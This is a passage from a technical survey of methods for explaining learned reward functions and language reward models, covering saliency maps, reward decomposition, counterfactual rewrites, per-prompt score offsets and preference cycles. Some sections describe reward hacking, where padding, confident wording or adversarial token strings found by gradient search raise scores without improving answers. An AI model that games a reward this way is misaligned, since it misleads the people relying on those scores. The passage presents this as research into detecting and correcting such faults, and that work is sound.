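Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same problem in a real chess position. The best move was a bishop move that trapped Black's rook and queen. White's queen had no part in the tactic, but removing it lowered the value of every move, so two earlier saliency methods marked it as important.

Their method, SARFA, first turns the action values into shares:

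P(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. Lowering every value by the same amount does not change the shares. SARFA then measures how much the chosen move's share falls when a piece is removed. It reduces the result if the removal also changes how the other moves compare with each other.

To test the maps, Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-level players:

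| Saliency map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Change in state value and policy | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's own value | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Both maps that were sensitive to the level did worse than no map. Puri and colleagues write that the last one was marginally better than none, which contradicts their own figures, so that row may be unreliable. The maps also explained the correct move, so they worked partly as hints. The test shows that SARFA points to relevant pieces, which is useful, but it doesn't show that players understood how the engine values moves.

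SARFA has two limits for reading a learned reward. First, its shares depend on the scale of the values. At the junction, halving the gap from 8 to 4 lowers the share of turning left by only 0.018, but with all rewards divided by ten, halving the gap from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers it by 0.09. Second, SARFA gives little weight to features that affect only the alternatives. In the chess position, it ignores a black pawn because removing that pawn would make a different bishop move better. But the pawn is part of why the engine scored the first bishop move higher than the second, and a plain difference between the two moves' values would include its effect.

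Other methods build the contrast into the network. Some agents have one output stream for the state value and another for the advantages. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes saliency maps for such an agent in a driving game. The advantage stream responded to nearby cars when they made the choice of action critical and to nothing when the road was clear. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a second network to produce the saliency map. The training favours regions that are enough to distinguish the chosen action from all others, and it requires that the rest of the image give the agent no preference among actions.

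### Checking a map by changing the game

Even a contrastive map only suggests an explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Only three of those claims had any further or more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested claims of this kind by changing the state of the game and having the game render the new image. Blurring produces images that the game could never show, and a network's output for such an image may mean little. In Breakout, the map was bright at a gap in the wall of bricks, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim the ball at such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the brightness did not move with the tunnel, but depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

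In saliency maps for the maze game Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues held the displayed score fixed, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes lowered the agent's return, by different amounts, but the brightness of the display on the map stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in return was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent clearly used the display in some way, but the map could not be used to tell how much each change would lower the return.

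The same approach works for a learned reward. One changes a feature in the game, takes both actions from the changed state, and recomputes the difference in their values. This also works for reward models that take only the picture after the move as input, like those for Atari. With these models, the two actions give different pictures, so there is no single picture in which to compute a contrastive gradient.

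### Counterfactual trajectories

Constructing informative changes by hand is slow. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automate part of the work. Each explanation compares a short stretch of the agent's behaviour with an alternative that starts in the same state, and gives the average reward per step for both. For example, a car averages 4 when it drives straight and 2 when it swerves towards the other lane. A reader might guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, and more pairs could show which.

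An agent's run contains many possible starting points and a huge number of alternatives. Wehner and colleagues choose among them with six criteria:

| Criterion | What the search prefers |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two stretches |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change that earlier explanations did not cover |
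| State importance | A starting state where the agent strongly favours some actions |
| Realism | An alternative that earns a high reward, since a trained agent would be more likely to do it |
| Sparsity | Short stretches |

The program rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with adjustable weights. Validity conflicts with both sparsity and proximity because longer and less similar stretches tend to have larger differences in reward.

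The main search algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for Go and other board games use to look ahead. From each state in the original run, it does the following:

1. It picks a promising partial alternative from those it has tried so far.
2. It extends that alternative by one action.
3. It continues with random actions until the stretch ends, and scores the resulting pair on the six criteria.
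4. It uses the score to update its estimates for all the choices that led there.

After ten such rounds, it commits to the best next action and starts again from there. At the end, it keeps the best pair from the whole run. A simpler algorithm makes the agent deviate three times and then lets it act as usual.

Wehner and colleagues tested both on a small grid representing a burning building, where the agent can rescue seven people and use a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward function from 1,000 expert runs and generated explanations of it. They tested the explanations on a neural network instead of on people. They trained the network on 800 explanations, described by 46 features such as the number of people rescued and the distance to the nearest one, to predict the average reward of each stretch and the difference between the two. They then compared its predictions with the learned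 reward function's output on new pairs.

| | Tree search | Deviate and continue | Random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The stand-in learned most from the tree search's explanations and least from the random ones. Even so, the correlation between its predictions and the true outputs was at most 0.60, so they explained at most about 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples, features that lose information, and a learned reward that gives different scores to similar situations.

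They also tried 30 sets of weights to see which criteria matter. Explanations were most informative when validity had a high weight. The result for state importance is harder to interpret. In three of four comparisons, the least informative set of weights gave it more than 0.9. The paper's formula for it is also highest when the agent has no preference between actions, the opposite of what the text describes, though this may be only a notation error. People may need different weights from a neural network, which can process many features at once and benefits less from short examples.

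When both stretches start in the same state, that state's potential cancels out of the comparison, but the potentials of the two final states still affect it. Without discounting, shaping changes the difference between the averages by the difference between the two final potentials, divided by the number of steps. Suppose the stretches with the car last three steps, and the potential is 9 where the swerving car ends up and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then raises the average for swerving from 2 to 5, above the 4 for driving straight, although the optimal policy is unchanged. Requiring both stretches to end in the same state would prevent this. If they end in different states, one can add the value of the final state to each total.

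### Splitting a value gap into named parts

Many reward functions are sums of parts that people can name, such as progress, fuel and damage. In that case the value gap splits into the same parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to predict a separate action value for each part c, so that Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a). The explanation for preferring a to b is the list of differences

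Δ_c = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

Suppose a spacecraft is coming down fast and can either fire its main engine or do nothing:

| Part of the reward | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landing | 60 | 53 | +7 |
| Speed | −3 | −7 | +4 |
| Distance to the pad | −5 | −6 | +1 |
| Fuel | −11 | −3 | −8 |
| Tilt | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 37 | 34 | +3 |

Such a list is hard to read when it has many parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of firing add up to 9. No single advantage is larger than that, but safe landing and speed together come to 11, which is enough to justify firing whatever the distance to the pad.

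A second set shows why both advantages are needed. Without the smaller one, the total advantage would be only 7, which the fuel penalty of 8 outweighs by itself, so fuel is the critical disadvantage. The short explanation is that a safer landing and a lower speed outweigh the extra fuel. It leaves out distance and tilt, which do not affect the conclusion.

The values of all the parts have to be based on the same future behaviour, or the explanation can be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared their training method with an earlier one that calculates each part's value as if the agent will later pursue that part alone. In a grid with treasure, gold and cliffs, an agent trained with the earlier method stood right below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed why. The part for gold predicted that the agent could still collect gold after hitting the wall, and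 the part for treasure predicted that it could still collect the treasure, but the agent could not follow both plans. The new method finds the best action for the total, then updates every part as if the agent will take that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts then converge to the correct values if the values are stored in a table.

The same display revealed a problem in Lunar Lander. The task's designers had added extra rewards, such as for slowing down and approaching the pad, to speed up learning. Near the landing site, these extra rewards dominated the agent's choices, and the rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence. Potential-based shaping would not affect the differences between actions' scores, so either the extra rewards are not exactly potential-based or their values were badly estimated.

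The method needs a reward that is already divided into named parts, but a learned reward is often a single network with one output. The explanation also depends on how the reward is divided. Moving 5 points for one action from "speed" to "safe landing" changes the explanation without changing the action's total.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) extends the idea to values that are not simple sums. Its agent predicts future quantities that people understand, such as the damage each type of unit will do, and a second network combines these predictions into an action value. To explain the gap between two actions' values, the method averages the second network's gradient along a straight line from the worse action's predictions to the better action's. Multiplying the average gradient for each prediction by the difference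 in that prediction between the two actions gives its share of the gap.

For example, let the value be x × y, with predictions of (3, 2) for action a and (1, 1) for action b. The values are 6 and 1, a gap of 5. Along the line from b to a, the gradient for x averages 1.5 and the gradient for y averages 2. The shares are 1.5 × 2 = 3 for x and 2 × 1 = 2 for y, which add up to 5. Using only the gradient at b would give a total of 3, and using only the one at a would give 7.

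Lin and colleagues used these shares to find flaws in agents that otherwise performed well. One agent had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart without letting the cart run off the track. Near the right edge, it sensibly pushed left because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image state near the left edge, it still pushed left, and the explanation showed that it gave too much weight to the angle of the pole. In a strategy game, another agent lost because it was saving money for an attack in one lane while its base in the other lane was under threat. It had predicted that a defence would work, but valued the attack more. Lin and colleagues think it had never lost in this way during training.

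A gap can also be split by when the rewards arrive. At the junction, the gap between left and right is −1 for the immediate reward and +9 for the reward one step later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits rewards this way with a trained network. In one Seaquest position, firing brought a reward sooner and waiting brought it later, after which the predictions for the two actions converged. A single number for the gap would have been close to zero and hidden this difference in timing.

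### Rewards learned as decision trees

Instead of explaining a network afterwards, one can learn a reward function in a form that people can read. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a transition and gives a fixed reward at the end of each branch. A small tree for a car might work like this:

- Is there an obstacle within 10 metres? If not, the reward is 0.
- If there is, is the car braking? If so, the reward is 1, and if not, it is −20.

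When there is an obstacle ahead, braking scores 21 more than driving on. When there is no obstacle, both actions end up on the same branch and get the same reward. A question about the state alone has the same answer for both actions, so any gap in reward comes from the question where their answers differ. The answers to the earlier questions give the conditions under which that difference matters.

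Wehner and colleagues cite several earlier examples. Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned trees from preferences, Kalra and Brown (2022) used trees trainable with gradients, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) inferred the goals of clinicians treating low blood pressure in intensive care. Wehner and colleagues warn that such readable forms can reduce performance.

Another option is to keep the network and fit a tree to its outputs, as Russell and Santos did in 2019. They ranked features by how much they mattered for single predictions and by how much they mattered overall, and trusted the explanation if the two rankings agreed. Michaud and colleagues object that the network may have faults that the simpler tree does not reproduce. A tree that matches the network on ordinary transitions could easily miss a high reward in a rare state, and an agent might find that state during training.

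### Tests with people

Reward decomposition has the best support from user studies. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people to judge which rewards different agents cared about most, in a driving task and in Pac-Man. Seeing the separate values improved their answers in both tasks. Adding a summary of the agent's most important moments did not improve them overall, but it seemed to help in the driving task when two types of reward mattered almost equally.

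In a 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues, participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a strategy game, then described how the agent worked as one test of their understanding. Those who saw bars for each type of reward, with or without saliency maps, gave significantly better descriptions than those who did not. The effect of saliency maps was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

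Participants also predicted each of the agent's decisions before seeing it, and explanations did not reliably help. In some situations, all groups did worse than random guessing. At three decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Some people with both kinds complained that there was too much to take in, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

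The researchers in these studies wrote the agents' rewards themselves, so the studies do not show whether people would notice a fault in a learned reward. Anderson and colleagues came close to testing this by accident. Their agent learned its values while still making occasional random moves, some of which hit its own side. As a result, it predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies, although after training it never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. Eight participants noticed the mistaken predictions, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

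## Comparing responses to the same prompt

A chatbot that answers one prompt at a time can't choose its prompts. All it can learn from a reward model is which responses to favour once a prompt has arrived. For the optimal policy in RLHF, this has a simple form:

log(π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) + (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / β

Here π is the trained chatbot, π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model gives y₁ a tenth as often as y₂, the reward for y₁ is 1.5 higher and β is 0.5. The reward gap multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by exp(1.5/0.5) = exp(3), or about 20, so the trained chatbot gives y₁ about twice as often as y₂. The formula doesn't use scores for any other prompt. A program that samples several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score also compares only scores for that prompt.

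The formula describes the end point of training. Before that point, one network has to learn to answer every prompt, so training on one prompt can also change its answers to others.

### One threshold for every prompt

Developers also use reward models as filters, for example to block any response that scores below some fixed number. Because each prompt has its own free offset, such a filter can block the wrong responses. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

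| Prompt | Score of the answer | Score of a plain refusal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day? | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.5 |
| How can I secretly read my partner's messages? | 3.1 | 3.6 | −0.5 |

A reward threshold of 0 blocks the answer about paracetamol and allows the one about spying. Comparing each answer's reward with that of a refusal of the same prompt reverses both decisions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the differences in reward imply that people would prefer the paracetamol answer to a refusal 82% of the time and the spying answer 38% of the time.

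*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also says that single scores have no meaning as probabilities, and recommends an extra calibration step for uses such as safety filters. Calibration requires outside information about quality, and it may not improve the selection. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted several corrections on half of their HelpSteer prompts and tested them on the other half, none clearly beat the raw scores.

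They also measured how much of a filter's error comes from comparing responses to different prompts. When the filter kept 30% of responses, selecting by the human ratings themselves would have given a mean helpfulness of 3.73, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for the raw scores. Taking the right number of responses from each prompt, without changing any model's ranking within a prompt, would have closed 0.36 to 0.48 points of this gap. Better rankings within prompts would have closed only another 0.04 to 0.06. These figures probably overstate the difference, because each response had only one rating and a filter that selects by those ratings also benefits from their noise.

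Subtracting a baseline for each prompt therefore helps to decide whether an answer is better than a refusal, but not to pick the best responses from a large pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the loss of quality with six reward models, and it also appeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Haiku 5.5 produced the scores.

### Ranking every one-token response

The main difficulty in comparing responses to the same prompt is the number of possible responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Brian Christian and colleagues avoided this by asking for a one-word answer and scoring every token in the reward model's vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code.

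They tested ten open reward models from five developers in 2025. Four of the models were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3, and they had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The table shows some of the highest and lowest scores for two small models from the same developer:

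| | GRM-Gemma2-2B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), love (4.34), sonder (4.22) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97) |
| Among the lowest | Slurs and words for murder and sexual violence (about −9.5) | Code such as .assertFalse (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31) |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

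Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear mostly in the rejected responses of the training data. They also suggest that the Gemma model's lowest scores reflect training for harmlessness and that the Llama model's reflect training for helpfulness.

These scores are all for the same prompt, so the difference between two of them implies how often people would prefer one response to the other. In the Llama model, "freedom" scores 1.08 higher than "love", which implies that people would prefer it 75% of the time. But "LOVE" also scores 0.97 higher than "love", which implies that people would prefer the capital letters 73% of the time. In the Gemma model, that difference is only 0.22, or 55%. The training data probably didn't include comparisons like these, so the percentages show how the models extrapolate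 rather than what people prefer.

The average score over all tokens ranged from −30.4 in one model to 16.6 in another, so Christian and colleagues compared the models by rank. For one comparison they used about 7,500 things, people and ideas from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had chosen between pairs of them. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, two rankings put a random pair in the same order with probability (1 + τ) / 2:

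| Rankings | Average τ | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models | 0.55 | 78% |
| A reward model and the website's visitors | 0.29 | 65% |

Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it 320th on average. The largest differences involved sex and identity. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the visitors and about 6,600th among the models. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some disagreement with the models is to be expected. These factors can't explain the disagreement among the models, which all answered the same prompt.

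Part of that disagreement comes from the language models that developers start from. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base model produced more similar rankings, even after accounting for leaderboard position. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed this up by comparing words for agency, such as freedom and success, with words for communion, such as love and friendship. Reward models built on Llama favoured agency, and those built on Gemma favoured communion. More preference data reduced the difference, but in the GRM family, which includes both models in the table, a striking gap remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences.

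### Changing the question

Christian and colleagues also used prompts asking for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. The scores for "best" were very similar to those for "greatest", but the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible".

When the prompt asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones, while five did the opposite when it asked for the worst thing. Raters usually say which response is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. They did not test this by training models on judgments of which response is worse.

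An offset can't cause these patterns, because they concern how scores vary within each prompt. It could explain why the highest-scoring answers they found for "worst" scored lower than those for "best". That difference is between the score levels of two prompts, so it may have nothing to do with how good the answers are.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After accounting for how positive each word was, Christian and colleagues found this effect in eight of the ten models for "worst" but in only two for "best".

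One-token answers are a tiny part of what a chatbot can write, so Christian and colleagues searched for longer ones with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which swaps one token at a time and uses the model's gradients to pick promising swaps. With three tokens, it found an answer to the "greatest" prompt, "LIFE." preceded by two asterisks, that the small Gemma model scored at 9.4. That is 4.9 higher than the single token "LOVE", which implies a preference of more than 99%. Longer searches found ungrammatical strings of praise and emoji with similar scores, which, like the three-token answer, a list of ordinary responses would have missed.

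### Edits that reverse a preference

Rankings show what scores highly but not why. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, take two responses to one prompt and use a language model to rewrite them slightly. Each rewrite changes a response along one of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or informativeness, and the reward model scores the new pair. A rewrite that changes the order of the scores is a flip. Rewrites that don't change the order show what the preference does not depend on.

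One of their examples involves a phone number and another involves dog fighting. Here is how an explanation of this type could look. Suppose someone asks for a stranger's phone number. Response A politely declines and scores 1.4, and response B suggests ways to find the number and scores 0.9. Three rewrites of A give these results:

| Rewrite of A | New score of A | Gap, A − B | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
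| Less clear | 1.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Less informative | 1.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Less protective of privacy | 0.3 | −0.6 | Yes |

A reader would conclude that A scores higher mainly because it protects the stranger's privacy. This conclusion applies to this pair, but the model might score privacy differently for another prompt.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with other rewriting methods on coverage, the share of comparisons for which a method finds the intended kind of rewrite. High coverage is useful, but it depends partly on the number of attempts. If each rewrite had a 10% chance of flipping the preference, 15 independent rewrites would produce at least one flip in 79% of comparisons, even if the attributes were unrelated to the reason for the preference.

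To describe a reward model as a whole, they calculate each attribute's preference flip rate, which is how often rewriting along that attribute causes a flip. Neither an offset nor the scale of the scores can affect this rate, but it does depend on how close the scores in each original pair were. A rewrite that lowers A's score by 0.6 causes a flip if A was ahead by 0.5, but not if A was ahead by 2. Flip rates are therefore best for comparing attributes on the same set of pairs. Also reporting the change in the score gap would show how close each rewrite came to causing a flip.

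### When a rewrite changes more than it should

The simplest way to measure how much a reward model favours an attribute, such as helpfulness, is to average the scores of responses that have it and subtract the average for responses that don't. But if helpful responses come mostly from prompts with high offsets, the difference includes the offsets. If they also contain fewer typos, it includes the effect of typos.

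A regression can remove the offsets. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied 160,800 pairs of responses from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features and fitted

score = αᵢ + Σ β_k × (1 if the text has feature k, otherwise 0) + error

where αᵢ is a separate constant for each prompt. It absorbs the offset, so the weights β_k depend only on differences within prompts.

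The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 in a reward model from before training on this dataset to 2.09 in one from after it, and the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a weight of 2.09 means people would prefer a harmless response to an otherwise similar harmful one 89% of the time.

The trained model still ranked 26% of the pairs differently from the human raters. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right, so some of the errors may be the raters'. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone often made the disagreement worse, although tone should not matter much to harmlessness.

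A regression accounts only for the features included in it. Rewriting one response and comparing it with the original holds more things constant, but the rewrite also introduces unintended changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only one attribute. They therefore rewrite the response, rewrite the result again, and compare the two rewrites, because both have been through the rewriting process.

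They tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that should have no effect on the score, which was whether the review began with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. For one review, the scores were:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the average effect from the double rewrite stayed close to zero, but the single rewrite and the simple difference in averages became less accurate.

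The correction provably works under two assumptions. The first is that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to correct typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one. The second is that side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. If typos lower the score of a helpful response more than that of an unhelpful one, the result can be biased. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average, as in a partial dependence plot, so single pairs are still worth checking.

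The correction matters for the well-known complaint that reward models favour long responses. Across several leading models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than with simple averages. They suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of how people measure it. Kim, Oh and Lee disagree. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, they describe a systematic tendency to favour longer responses and train reward models on rewritten pairs that separate length from content.

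The two papers do not necessarily contradict each other, since reward models differ and a response can be made longer in different ways. Adding useful detail tests something different from repeating the same point, so anyone who reports a length effect should say what the extra words contained.

### Training a model to write explanations

A fixed list of attributes can miss what a reward model actually responds to, and testing every attribute on every pair takes many rewrites. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose explanations in its own words, such as "answers the question before giving context". Training works as follows:

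1. GPT-4o writes explanations for pairs of responses, and a smaller language model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
2. For each new pair, the explainer proposes several behaviours that might account for the higher score.
3. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
4. The reward model scores the rewrites. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
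5. The explainer learns from these results through DPO, with explanations that passed as the preferred ones.

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs with three explanations each. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test, using an explainer with about 4 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Method | Adding | Removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Contrastive explanations | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
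| | GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| | RewardExplainer | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Contrastive explanations | 29.7 | 28.5 | 23.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 49.8 | 44.3 | 35.0 |
| | RewardExplainer | 59.4 | 51.7 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Contrastive explanations | 24.9 | 25.7 | 19.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 48.8 | 46.9 | 38.1 |
| | RewardExplainer | 55.8 | 53.3 | 42.9 |

Training the explainer on the reward model's own scores helped. Before that step, it passed both tests only 27% to 38% of the time. But more than half of the final explanations still failed at least one test, for all three reward models and all three explainer sizes.

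The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. He et al. had GPT-4o pick three attributes from Jiang et al.'s list for each pair, and a broad label such as "clarity" is harder to add or remove than a specific behaviour. RewardExplainer had also been trained on the kind of test He et al. used to evaluate it.

Many of the explanations that failed still sounded right. A separate language model read each explanation and guessed which response it described. For FsfairX-LLaMA3, the guess matched the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, but only 48% of the explanations passed both tests. An explanation can correctly describe a difference between two responses that has no effect on the score.

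Testing in both directions partly protects against the side effects of rewriting. Suppose a behaviour's true effect on the score is δ, and every rewrite also changes the score by ε, for example by correcting typos. Adding the behaviour then changes the score by δ + ε, and removing it changes the score by −δ + ε. An explanation passes both tests only if δ is larger than the size of ε, so a behaviour with no effect always fails, but so does a real cause whose effect is too small. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.8, adding the behaviour raises the score by 1.3, but removing it also raises the score, by 0.3, so the explanation fails. Reporting both changes is better than reporting only a pass or a fail, because half the difference between them is the true effect, here 0.5.

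Side effects are rarely so regular. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed behaviour was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was unclear about whether cattle have wings. Its rewrite added an opening sentence saying that they cannot fly, and the score rose by 2.7. The rewrite of the higher-scoring response moved the correct answer from the beginning to the end of the explanation, and the score fell by 1.3. The first rewrite also made the response clearer about the facts, so the second change in score is probably the better estimate of how much directness affects the score.

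He and colleagues also used the explanations to look for faults. In 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six behaviours that may raise scores without improving the answer, including padding, confident wording and seemingly invented precision about uncertainty. They then added such behaviours to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep scoring those responses below the better ones. Its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for about 2.5 points of the gain.

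### Preferences that go round in a circle

All these methods assume that one number per response can describe what people prefer. Sometimes it can't. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and three equally large groups of raters rank them differently:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each group of raters ranks the responses consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

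Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same percentages to show why no reward model can fit such data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of two thirds requires a gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps round the circle would have to add up to 2.08. But for any scores,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Even with more data, the model can do no better than give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Someone who read those scores would conclude that people have no preference, when two thirds of them agree about each pair.

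Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that people distinguish but the model's internal representation does not. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation preserves but no set of scores can fit.

In the example, a coarse representation might treat A and C as identical. Averaged over the responses it can't tell apart, every preference then becomes 50%, and equal scores fit perfectly. A finer representation separates all three responses and reveals the circle:

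| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C look identical | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| All three look different | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

These are average losses per comparison of two different responses. The finer representation moves the loss from one column to the other without reducing it.

Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation becomes finer, the embedding loss tends to fall while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. In experiments with simulated raters, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot responses, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, a finer representation contains everything in a coarser one, so a perfectly fitted score could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well. A rise in the total must therefore come from how the scores were fitted or from limits on the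 scores, not from the cycles alone.

Most preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so it is hard to tell how common cycles are. A researcher can look for them by collecting many judgments on each pair among three responses, A, B and C. The percentages of judgments that favor A over B, B over C, and C over A are then converted to log-odds and added. If the sum is further from zero than chance would explain, no single score can describe those preferences. A model that reads both responses at once and predicts which one people prefer can represent a cycle, but it then has no single ranking. Reporting each group of raters' preferences separately would keep the rankings and show where they conflict.

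## Tracing a score difference inside a language reward model

Rewriting a response shows which changes to the text alter its score, but not how the reward model computes that score. Finding that out requires looking at the numbers inside the network, which is possible for openly released reward models but not for the private ones that AI companies use. The last step of the computation is the easiest to follow.

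### From hidden states to a score gap

A language model represents each token of a text by a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A typical reward model takes the hidden state h of the last token, which can draw on everything before it, and computes

r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both fixed after training. The dot means that each number in h is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

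r(A) − r(B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

The constant b cancels. Suppose that w = (2, −1) and b = 5, and that three responses have these hidden states:

| Response | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 6 − 1 + 5 = 10 |
| B | (1, 3) | 2 − 3 + 5 = 4 |
| C | (4, 3) | 8 − 3 + 5 = 10 |

The hidden states of A and B differ by (2, −2), so the gap is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 6. The hidden states of C and A differ by (1, 2), but this difference has no effect on the score because the gap is 2 − 2 = 0. If the prompt added (10, 0) to all three hidden states, every score would rise by 20 and the gaps would stay the same, which is one way a per-prompt offset can arise.

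Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and people can rarely interpret one on its own. A useful explanation has to divide the score difference in some other way, such as by how much each part of the network contributed.

### Following the gap through the layers

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for this purpose, released in April 2026. Each layer of the network has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The library relies on the fact that every block adds its output to a running total, which after the last layer is the final hidden state. The gap is therefore a sum with one term per block, w · (the block's output for A − its output for B), plus a term for the initial representation of the last token. The sum is exact only if the network's final normalisation step rescales both responses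 equally.

The library has three main tools:

- Layer projection applies w to the running total after each layer, which shows how the gap builds up.
- Component attribution calculates each block's term in the sum.
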